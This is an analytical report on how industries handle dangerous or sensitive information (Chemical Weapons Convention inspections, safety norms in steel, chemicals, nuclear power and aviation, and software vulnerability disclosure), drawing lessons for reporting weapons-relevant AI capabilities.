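A chemical company's advantage over its rivals may be a catalyst, a temperature or the order in which it adds ingredients. The treaty's Confidentiality Annex therefore requires measures to protect sensitive installations and prevent the disclosure of confidential data. The main safeguard for a Schedule 2 plant is a facility agreement, which the OPCW negotiates with the government, with the company taking part. It sets out which areas inspectors may enter, where they may take samples and which records they may read. A company with a secret catalyst, for example, could offer samples of its raw materials and finished product but not of the mixture in between.

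Inspectors must be able to resolve any suspicion, so a company cannot just refuse them access. If it objects to their entering a room, it has to satisfy them another way, perhaps by showing them more records or by covering sensitive equipment before letting them in. Governments can reject individual inspectors in advance, and inspectors who wrongly reveal information face personal liability and sanctions.

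The treaty also lets any member country demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, whether or not the site has ever filed a declaration. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council (31 members) vote against it within 12 hours. The inspectors and the host government then negotiate which places, records and data the inspectors may see, a procedure called managed access. The site has to reveal only the minimum needed to demonstrate compliance. In the United States, if the owner refuses entry, the government must obtain a search warrant.

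### Why the industry agreed

On 15 April 1997, Frederick Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, told senators that the treaty was "the right thing to do". The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), includes a letter of support from his board, signed by executives of companies such as Dow, DuPont and Monsanto. Their support may well have been sincere, but it was also in their companies' interest.

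The CMA recognised early that opposing a ban on poison gas would look terrible. The industry was also trying to improve its reputation for safety through a programme called Responsible Care. Supporting the treaty was good publicity, and the companies gave up no weapons business by doing so.

The treaty would also hurt companies in countries that stayed out. Members could trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members for only the first three years, and all the US industry's major trading partners had signed. Webber estimated that the trade ban would affect $500–600 million a year in imports and exports, correcting an earlier claim that exports alone would fall by $600 million. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the committee and opposed the treaty, said that amiton accounted for more than half of the CMA's latest figure and went mostly to countries that had not ratified. Webber could not confirm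 this and promised an analysis, but it was not available when the committee printed its record. Even the original $600 million was only about 1 per cent of the industry's $60 billion in exports. The CMA had supported a ban on chemical weapons since 1978, so trade probably explains the urgency of its 1997 campaign better than its original decision to support a ban.

Equal treatment was probably a stronger reason. Webber said that American companies already faced the world's toughest export controls and the treaty would make other countries do what the United States was already doing. As Florini argues, companies that expect strict rules at home may support international ones because their foreign competitors must follow them too. They may also accept reasonable rules to avoid harsher ones later. The treaty largely solved the problem of companies waiting for rivals to disclose first, because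 companies in every member country had to report under the same rules.

The convention added little work for large companies. The industry spent about $4.9 billion complying with US environmental rules in 1992, and one manufacturer with 50,000 employees had about 1,700 working mostly on reports to regulators. The largest firms therefore did not expect to need significantly more staff. They were also familiar with the new rules because they had helped write them.

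### The case against the treaty

Helms pointed out that the CMA represented only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. He quoted the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who argued that big companies' skill in dealing with regulators is a barrier to smaller competitors. The Office of Technology Assessment had likewise found that reporting would be proportionately harder for small firms. Companies would also have to pay for their own preparations. The Pentagon estimated that an inspection could cost a large site with secret defence work $200,000 to $500,000, though the Office thought this might be too high.

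The Clinton administration replied that the treaty would require little of most companies. It expected about 2,000 US sites to file declarations, over 90 per cent of them on the simple form for unlisted chemicals, and routine inspections at about 40 commercial sites a year. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, a separate association of mostly small chemical makers also wanted the Senate to approve the treaty. The CMA's own members were not unanimous. Dixie Chemical feared that visitors could learn its methods by seeing how it arranged its equipment. A letter of concern from Sterling Chemicals was read at the hearing, although another Sterling executive had signed the CMA's letter the day before.

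Espionage was the more serious objection. In 1989 Will Carpenter, who led the CMA's work on the treaty, had said that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Webber told the committee that later negotiations had fixed the problem. Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, was not convinced. In a mock inspection of a rocket propellant plant, samples taken outside the building had revealed classified information about the ingredients and the process. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department answered that escorts would control how inspectors used their instruments. Bailey replied that an inspector could take a sample with a device disguised as a pen.

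Bailey was right that controlling access to a building does not stop chemicals from escaping it. But her main concern was challenge inspections, and the OPCW reported in October 2025 that no country had ever requested one. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that routine inspections might increase industrial espionage only slightly, because spies already had many other methods.

The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect (*Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, Issues in Science and Technology).

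### How much the inspectors see

By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, or roughly 170 a year. It planned 200 for 2025, including 130 at "other" facilities, which is few for such a large category. The treaty also caps combined inspections of Schedule 3 and other facilities in any one country at 20 a year or three plus 5 per cent of the declared sites, whichever is lower.

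In 1997 the United States expected to have up to 1,900 such sites. Three plus 5 per cent of that number would be 98, so the limit of 20 inspections a year applied, and an average site could expect a visit once in 95 years. A country with 40 sites could receive five inspections a year, or one per site every eight years. The burden is less equal than the industry had wanted, and a cheat in a large country has a good chance of avoiding a routine visit. Defenders of the system can answer that even a small risk may deter a company with a legitimate business to lose, and that the limit does not apply to challenge inspections.

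Some declarations also arrive late. For 2024, 76 countries submitted declarations by the deadline, including seven with nothing to declare, and the total number of countries that had submitted them reached 101 a year later. The OPCW may not know to inspect a new plant until the country declares it.

New production methods create another gap. The administration told the Senate that plants making unlisted chemicals by biological processes, such as breweries, would be exempt from declarations. This spared brewers needless paperwork, but biological processes can make many other chemicals. New chemicals are also a problem. Researchers showed in 2022 that drug-design software can propose toxic molecules that are on no schedule. The treaty still bans their use as weapons, and governments can add them to the schedules. But because the system discloses what companies produce, it can miss a weapons-relevant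 capability that one of them has just discovered. A company that found a new compound as dangerous as amiton, and made only a few grams of it, would not have to declare it.

Declarations also depend on honesty. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, but the OPCW could never verify that its declaration was complete. Syrian forces used chemical weapons after the country joined, and even then no member state requested a challenge inspection.

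## How steel, chemicals, nuclear power and aviation adopted safety norms

The Chemical Weapons Convention is legally binding, but many industries have tried to become safer through standards that companies expect of one another. In steel, chemicals, nuclear power and aviation, these norms were mostly meant to prevent accidents, which differ from weapons in important ways. But these four industries kept unusually good records, which help explain why companies follow a safety norm when it costs them money.

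### Steel and "Safety First"

American factories were very dangerous in 1900, partly because accidents cost employers so little. According to Mark Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, courts usually rejected a claim if the worker had accepted the risk or was partly to blame, or if a fellow employee had caused the injury. Only about half of fatal injuries led to any compensation, and the average payment was about half a year's wages. The iron and steel industry had about 220 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers in 1907 and 26.3 in 2019, according to Roots of Progress' *How factories were made safe*.

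Journalists and reformers publicised the dangers of steelmaking, and the steel companies feared that accidents would make workers more militant and help unions. U.S. Steel, one of the first to act, hired safety engineers, taught workers about hazards, set up its own compensation scheme and used the slogan "Safety First". In 1913 companies founded the National Safety Council to share what they knew about preventing accidents. Its first president was the chief attorney of Illinois Steel, according to the Encyclopedia of Chicago. The council made the slogan famous and preferred training and voluntary standards to compulsory ones.

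Meanwhile, new laws were making accidents expensive. After Congress limited railways' legal defences in 1908, the cost to a railway of a worker's death rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000. A device that cost $1,000 and prevented one death would have lost money before the law and saved money after it. In 1910 New York became the first state to pass a workers' compensation law, which made employers pay a fixed rate for every injury, whether or not the worker could prove negligence. Another 44 states passed such laws between 1911 and 1921. Many businesses liked the laws because they made costs more predictable.

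Aldrich credits these laws with starting the long decline in workplace injuries. Large companies suddenly began to guard their machines, look for hidden dangers and set up safety departments. In steel, deaths fell from 0.40 per million hours worked in 1910–13 to 0.13 in 1937–39, and injuries fell from 44.1 to 11.7. Electrification also made factories safer, as did having fewer inexperienced new workers.

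Small companies paid much the same insurance premium however many of their workers got hurt, and Aldrich finds that the laws had little effect on them. In the late 1940s, a federal survey of the Chicago area found that workers in smaller factories were still at risk despite improvements in larger ones. Small companies could hear the "safety first" slogan as easily as large ones, so this rough comparison suggests that cost mattered more than the norm did.

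Publishing information helped too, at least on the railways. In 1889–90 a new federal commission published its first accident statistics, which showed how often railwaymen died while coupling freight cars or riding on top of them to work the brakes. Congress made automatic couplers and air brakes compulsory in 1893. Coupling deaths among American train crews fell from 1.73 per thousand workers in 1889 to 0.78 in 1901. The railways had begun installing the equipment before the law passed, because it also made them more productive.

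### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Except for those who lived near a plant, people did not distinguish one company from another. This kind of distrust seems to lead industries to police themselves. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only where the public and government think an industry is unsafe or cannot be trusted.

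Canadian chemical makers launched the Responsible Care programme in 1985. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade association, adopted it in 1989 and required all its members to take part. The programme's six codes specified more than 100 management practices but did not set the results companies had to achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper.

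Every year, each company assessed its own progress and sent the CMA a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check it. When King and Lenox published their study in 2000, the CMA had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes. A CMA board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

#### Why a company might join and do nothing

In a hypothetical industry of 100 equal companies, each clean-up costs a company $10 million and improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $30 million, which all 100 companies share equally. If every company cleans up, each spends $10 million and gets back $30 million. But a company that cleans up alone gets back only $300,000 and loses $9.7 million. Each company does better by letting the others clean up and sharing the benefit, which economists call free riding.

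A very large company may still clean up alone, because one that received 40 per cent of the benefit would gain $12 million from its own clean-up, more than the cost. King and Lenox cite DuPont as a company with enough at stake to join regardless of what others did. A penalty of more than $9.7 million for failing to clean up would give the other companies sufficient reason to act, but antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

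Some scholars think penalties are unnecessary because executives can embarrass a careless company at meetings, managers can come to share new values, and companies can teach one another methods that save money. King and Lenox tested whether these influences were enough.

#### Did members pollute less?

The study covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, the US government's database of pollution reports. It weighted chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. It then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each facility's emissions were above or below that level.

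Companies that polluted more than others in their part of the chemical industry were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar facilities. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, this difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the study. They found no evidence that the programme had helped. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that the programme may not have caused.

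Comparing members with non-members is hard because companies choose whether to join. If those with the most difficult pollution problems join to get help, the programme will look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by looking at a company's other plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join. If it does, its Louisiana plant becomes a member for reasons unrelated to pollution there.

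Their 2013 study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year. An earlier draft, with a smaller sample, found an increase of 7–9 per cent in air pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the analysis. It's therefore uncertain how much harm the programme did, if any, but neither the study nor the draft found that it reduced pollution.

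#### Accidents were different

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* estimates that membership prevented about three such accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. This is probably too high, because it implies that members' plants would otherwise have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members' plants, and the result only just passes a lenient statistical test. When the economists matched members' plants with similar ones instead, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

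Their explanation for the difference is persuasive. Preventing accidents lowers a company's liability and insurance costs, and often requires only more attention from managers. Workers also have an obvious reason to cooperate. Reducing pollution, however, usually requires new equipment, and because some of the chemicals were unregulated, a company might gain nothing by it.

#### Outside certification

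The industry responded to some of this criticism. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the association had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify. From 2005, members also needed an outside body to certify that they were following Responsible Care.

Third-party certification was the kind of reform critics had wanted, but it made little measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Certification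 may have had benefits too small for these studies to detect. A more likely explanation is that a certifier can confirm that a company has a proper management system without requiring it to pollute less.

More than 150 companies took part in Responsible Care in 2023, and they reported fewer injuries and lower emissions of some kinds, according to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council reports banner year for Responsible Care program*. Like the industry's earlier figures, these lack a comparison with non-members.

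### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to stricter government rules. Two months later, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

After the 2010 spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 companies operated 104 US reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other power companies for that one visit. They prepared for two weeks, spent two weeks at the plant, and took a week or two to write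 and review their report.

INPO showed the results only to chief executives and site managers. It shared useful lessons with other plants on a private website, without naming the site they came from. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the 26 chief executives and told them every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. About 40 per cent of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent received a 3 or 4. An executive whose site received a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. A plant that received a 5 had to shut down, which had last happened in the late 1980s.

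The meetings made chief executives pay attention. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units but was less clear about two of its coal-fired ones.

#### What made companies cooperate

INPO had several advantages over Responsible Care. It had only a few member companies, and because regulation limited competition between them, a company that spent more on safety had less reason to fear losing business to a rival. Each company also knew that an accident at another's plant could ruin its own business.

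INPO also reports serious problems at particular plants to a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can order a shutdown. According to King and Lenox, INPO had given the NRC its own assessment of a plant twice by 2000, and the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. They suggest that effective self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and don't belong to its trade association.

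Insurance adds to the pressure. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. INPO membership is formally voluntary, but Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, argues that a US plant would find it nearly impossible to get insurance without it. He also points out that the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, in effect makes nuclear plants insure one another.

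The evidence that INPO works is good but indirect. Camacho describes a 1998 MIT study that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Each simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so plants had a commercial reason to follow INPO's advice. The United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since, but such accidents are so rare that this is weak evidence of INPO's effect. The NRC was also inspecting the same plants, so some of the improvement may be due to its inspections.

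#### The newcomers

INPO now faces companies that may not share the old operators' outlook. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a government programme for new reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join, while an adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because INPO's methods might not suit small reactors. This concern is reasonable, since INPO developed its methods for large plants. INPO's strategy chief said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that INPO had set up a committee to hear what new companies needed.

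The NRC plans to reduce its inspections of power plants, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has partly justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. But that culture developed under close government inspection, and several new companies have not yet committed to INPO's part of the system. In its section of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, INPO says that new construction and other projects are likely to test it "like never before".

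### Aviation and the neutral recipient

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for telling other airlines.

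The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried to fix this with a reporting programme in 1975. The following year it handed the job of receiving reports to NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, which had aviation experts but did not punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work on 15 April 1976, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA runs it with FAA funding.

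#### One report

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* includes a 2023 notice about a navigation beacon called Gipper. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the holding pattern there, the loop aircraft fly while waiting. A pilot following one chart could break an instruction without meaning to and then decide to file a report.

The pilot sends a report form to NASA online or by post. Two analysts read it within five working days, and an analyst may telephone the pilot to clarify the details. They realise that the charts could mislead other crews, so they send a notice to the FAA without the pilot's name. For a more urgent danger, they would issue an "alert bulletin".

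NASA then removes the strip that identifies the pilot from the form and returns it to the pilot as proof of the report. Analysts combine reports about the same event and add selected ones, without identifying details, to a public database. They destroy the originals. ASRS has no authority to correct a chart itself, but in the Gipper case an FAA office replied that the charts should be correct by 5 October 2023.

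If the FAA learns of the pilot's mistake some other way, it may still record a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if all these conditions apply:

- the violation was not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

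Pilots therefore have a good reason to report honest mistakes quickly but gain nothing by reporting rules they broke on purpose.

#### What the reports show

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In 2025 it received an average of 11,000 a month, according to AIN's *ACSF ASAP reports dip, altitude deviation still tops* (2025). By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts.

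These numbers show that people trust the system enough to use it, but not how much safer it has made flying. NASA says the reports contributed to several important changes, including a 1981 rule against distracting pilots at critical moments of a flight, but acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. NASA warns that some groups are more willing to report than others, so the number of reports is only a minimum for the number of events. An increase in reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report.

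### Comparing the four industries

| Industry | What prompted the norm | What enforced it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | Frequent deaths, bad publicity and fear of unions | Laws that made employers pay for injuries | Death rate fell by about two-thirds from 1910–13 to 1937–39 |
| Chemicals | Bhopal and public distrust | Peer pressure, then outside certification from 2005 | Probably fewer accidents, but no sign of less pollution |
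| Nuclear power | Three Mile Island | Peer review, insurers and a government regulator | Fewer unexpected shutdowns; serious accidents too rare to judge |
| Aviation | The crash of TWA 514 | No duty to report to ASRS, but limited immunity for those who do | Over 8,150 alerts; number of accidents prevented unknown |

In steel and nuclear power, outsiders made it expensive for companies to ignore safety. Aviation instead reduced the penalties for reporting safety problems. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, did neither for pollution, where its record is weakest.

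Voluntary programmes have also failed when governments relied on them too heavily. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary scheme. Banks such as Bear Stearns badly underestimated the danger of a fall in house prices, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the scheme, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

### What carries over to weapons-relevant capabilities

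The near miss before the TWA crash is the closest parallel to a capability warning. United knew about a danger to other airlines' passengers but had no established way to warn those airlines. An AI or biotechnology company could be in the same position if it discovered a dangerous capability that its rivals were about to build. A neutral body with expert staff and no power to punish could help by receiving such warnings, as NASA does in aviation.

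Some details of the aviation system would not transfer. ASRS hides the reporter's name but publishes the hazard, because a mistake on a chart is of little use to an attacker. The hazard may be the most sensitive part of a report about a weapons-relevant capability. Removing names would also protect developers less, since so few companies build the most capable AI models. The immunity covers only penalties from the FAA, so a developer worried about lawsuits from injured people or state governments would need much broader protection.

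INPO's private meetings are better suited to dangerous information, but the public has to trust that someone is acting on it. In nuclear power, the NRC can inspect plants independently. A private group of AI developers would need a similarly capable regulator overseeing it, because outsiders could not otherwise tell whether its members were correcting one another's mistakes or covering them up.

Developers of dual-use technology also have less incentive to prevent harm. Steelmakers and nuclear operators paid for many of their own accidents. If someone uses a company's product to make a weapon, most of the victims will be strangers, and investigators may never trace the attack back to the company. In this respect a weapons-relevant capability is more like pollution than a factory accident, and Responsible Care did not reduce pollution. AI companies' voluntary commitments share one of Responsible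 Care's weaknesses when they let each company set its own targets. One possible remedy, based on compensation laws, is to make developers pay for more of the harm. A flat insurance premium would not do this, as the experience of small manufacturers showed, because a careless developer would pay no more than a careful one.

It would also be harder to tell whether a norm was working. Steel companies could count injuries every month, and King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because American law required chemical plants to report their emissions. No comparable public record exists for weapons-relevant capabilities. Even a good record on everyday incidents might be a poor guide to the risk of a major one. In the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), experts on offshore drilling warned that large accidents mostly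 have different causes from those that workplace safety programmes target. A developer could likewise handle thousands of minor misuse reports well and still miss a capability that would help someone build a weapon.

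## Disclosure of software vulnerabilities

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone misuse a program. Reporting one is risky because exploiting the flaw takes much the same information as fixing it. After decades of argument, most of the industry has settled on coordinated disclosure, which starts with a private report to the software's maker.

### From threats to rewards

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled perhaps 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected. The administrators fighting it had no central place to share what they learned. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC reported flaws privately to software vendors and generally warned the public only once a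 fix existed.

Vendors had little reason to fix flaws quickly. From 1993, frustrated researchers used a mailing list called Bugtraq to publish full details of flaws, sometimes with working attack code. Supporters of this "full disclosure" argued that criminals often knew about the flaws already and that only embarrassment made vendors act. In 2001, after several destructive worms, Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy". His criticism was reasonable for ready-made attack code. But one of those worms, Code Red, exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier, so users who were slow to install the patch were also part of the problem.

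Some vendors went to court over disclosures. In 2005 Cisco and a security company sued Michael Lynn, who had just resigned from the security company to give a talk on how attackers could take over Cisco's routers. Workers had already torn his slides out of the printed conference materials.

The compromise was to give vendors a deadline to fix a flaw before it was published. In 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish a flaw after 45 days, with or without a patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, began in 2014 with a 90-day limit. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google soon added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch almost ready.

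Vendors also began to pay people who reported flaws. Netscape did so for its browser in 1995, and Google and Microsoft started large "bug bounty" programmes in 2010 and 2013. When the Pentagon ran one in 2016, about 1,400 hackers signed up and found 138 valid flaws, for a total of about $150,000. Bounties compete with brokers who buy flaws for governments to use. One broker, Zerodium, advertised up to $2.5 million in 2019 for a way to take over an Android phone.

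Researchers also wanted protection from lawsuits, so many vendors now promise not to sue those who follow their rules. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. These protections don't bind state prosecutors or other companies. They cover outsiders who test someone else's product, whereas the safe harbour that Kolt and colleagues propose for AI would protect companies reporting on their own products. That is a bigger concession because the company may have caused the problem.

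### One disclosure, step by step

Suppose a researcher finds that strangers can take control of a popular home router. She writes privately to the manufacturer, explains how to reproduce the flaw and sets a 90-day deadline. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) advises finders to state what an attacker would gain, because the severity of a flaw depends on this and reports often omit it.

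The manufacturer reproduces the flaw, writes a patch and tests it. The flaw also gets a CVE number, which is a public identifier. If other manufacturers use the same faulty component, CERT/CC can act as coordinator and contact them all. Without coordination, the first company to release a patch would expose its rivals' customers to attack. Companies that package the software for others may receive the patch early under an embargo, a promise to keep it secret until an agreed time.

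The manufacturer then releases the patch with a short notice, and the researcher publishes the technical details later. Under the rules Project Zero adopted in 2021, the dates would be as follows:

| What happens | When the details come out |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer releases a patch on day 60 | Day 90, to give users 30 days to install it |
| The manufacturer releases a patch on day 85 | Day 115, for the same reason |
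| The manufacturer does nothing | Day 90, without a patch |
| Attackers are already using the flaw and no patch appears | Day 7 |

If the manufacturer never replies, the researcher can ask CERT/CC to try. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after it first tries to contact the manufacturer. It might advise owners to switch off remote access or replace the router. Attackers will read the notice too, so some owners may be worse off for a time. But manufacturers could ignore the threat of publication if no one ever carried it out.

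In 2025 Project Zero began testing a more limited form of disclosure. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it announces the vendor, the product and the disclosure deadline, but nothing about the flaw itself. Companies that build on the product then know to expect a patch. Attackers also learn which product has a flaw, though this narrows their search very little when the product is as large as Windows.

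### Does the threat of publication work?

The best-known evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company behind Bugtraq. It estimated that publishing a vulnerability made a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 2 per cent chance of releasing a patch on any given day, publication would raise this to almost 5 per cent and cut the typical wait from about five weeks to two.

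This measures what vendors do after publication, so it supports deadlines only indirectly. A vendor that will have to hurry after publication has a reason to start earlier if it knows the date in advance. Project Zero's own figures are more direct evidence of the effect of a deadline. Vendors fixed 93 per cent of the 376 flaws it reported under its deadline from 2019 to 2021, and the average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days to 52 over roughly three years. These figures have no comparison group, and most of the flaws were in products of large companies that had the resources to respond.

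The older data are also hard to interpret. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora's team had made available, and found that publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. The post suggests that researchers reported the worst flaws privately and vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that patches took 35 per cent longer under private disclosure, or 63 per cent longer in a later version of the model. But this appears to misread the model, in which a positive number means faster patching. Both versions of the model also explain little of the variation, so they are weak evidence either way.

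Publication also helps attackers. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, found that disclosure made attacks more frequent, though they then declined over time. Attackers can learn about a flaw even from an unexplained patch, by comparing the old and new versions of the software. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis of 15 months of data. In about nine of those months, attackers exploited flaws at a higher rate than defenders patched them.

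Deadlines therefore seem to make vendors faster, but users benefit only if they install the patches.

### When the government finds the flaw

Intelligence agencies also look for flaws and can use unpatched ones to spy. The US government decides whether to tell the vendor about a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current charter dates from 2017. An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA). A board from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury and the CIA, then weighs the danger to the public against the flaw's value for spying and law enforcement. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to tell the vendor within seven business days. Each year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

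Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the process is "tilted toward secrecy". He was writing about weaknesses in cryptography that AI companies had reported to the government, and he thinks the process probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He wants people from outside the national security agencies to take part in disclosure decisions. The board's civilian departments partly meet this aim, but the NSA runs the secretariat and has a strong interest in keeping flaws secret.

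The Heartbleed flaw, made public in 2014, let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from servers. Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years and used it. The NSA denied this, and outsiders cannot verify either account. The US government first published a count of the flaws it disclosed for the 2023 fiscal year. It reported 39 disclosures but not how many flaws it kept secret.

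Agreements with contractors can also keep a flaw out of the process. In 2016 the FBI did not submit the method it had bought for unlocking a terrorist's iPhone, because it hadn't bought the technical details.

Keeping a software flaw secret can lead to serious harm. The NSA reportedly exploited one Windows flaw for more than five years before someone stole the tool it used. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, the thieves published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry worm used it to spread, disrupting hospitals across England.

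The case for secrecy depends on how soon someone else would find the same flaw. If nobody would, disclosure gives up a source of intelligence and protects few people. In 2017 RAND researchers studied a private collection of secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discover about 6 per cent of them in a year. A Harvard group that used vendors' public records put the figure at 15 to 20 per cent. Both estimates predate AI systems that can search for flaws, and these systems probably weaken the case for secrecy.

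### The PHP emergency

A small group of volunteers and paid developers maintains PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. In October 2026 the group released urgent fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a web server.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer noticed the first signs of one of the vulnerabilities in 2024, while fixing a problem found by an outside audit. Nobody knew how to exploit the vulnerability. Every proposed fix risked breaking other software, and the security team made decisions by consensus, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

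On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a way to exploit the flaw. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported it 13 days later. A government keeping this flaw secret for its own use could not have relied on others failing to find it. However, this is only one case, and all three were examining the same software with modern tools.

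The Foundation then made the fix its top priority, and it arrived 71 days after the first report. Outside pressure was one reason, but by then the team also had proof of the danger and money for more staff.

#### Too many reports

AI has made software flaws easier to look for, but people still have to check the results. Daubois, a member of PHP's security team, reports that from July to mid-October the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 other reports as harmless, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. The team still had a backlog. Daubois says that ruling out unchecked AI output takes as long as confirming a real flaw.

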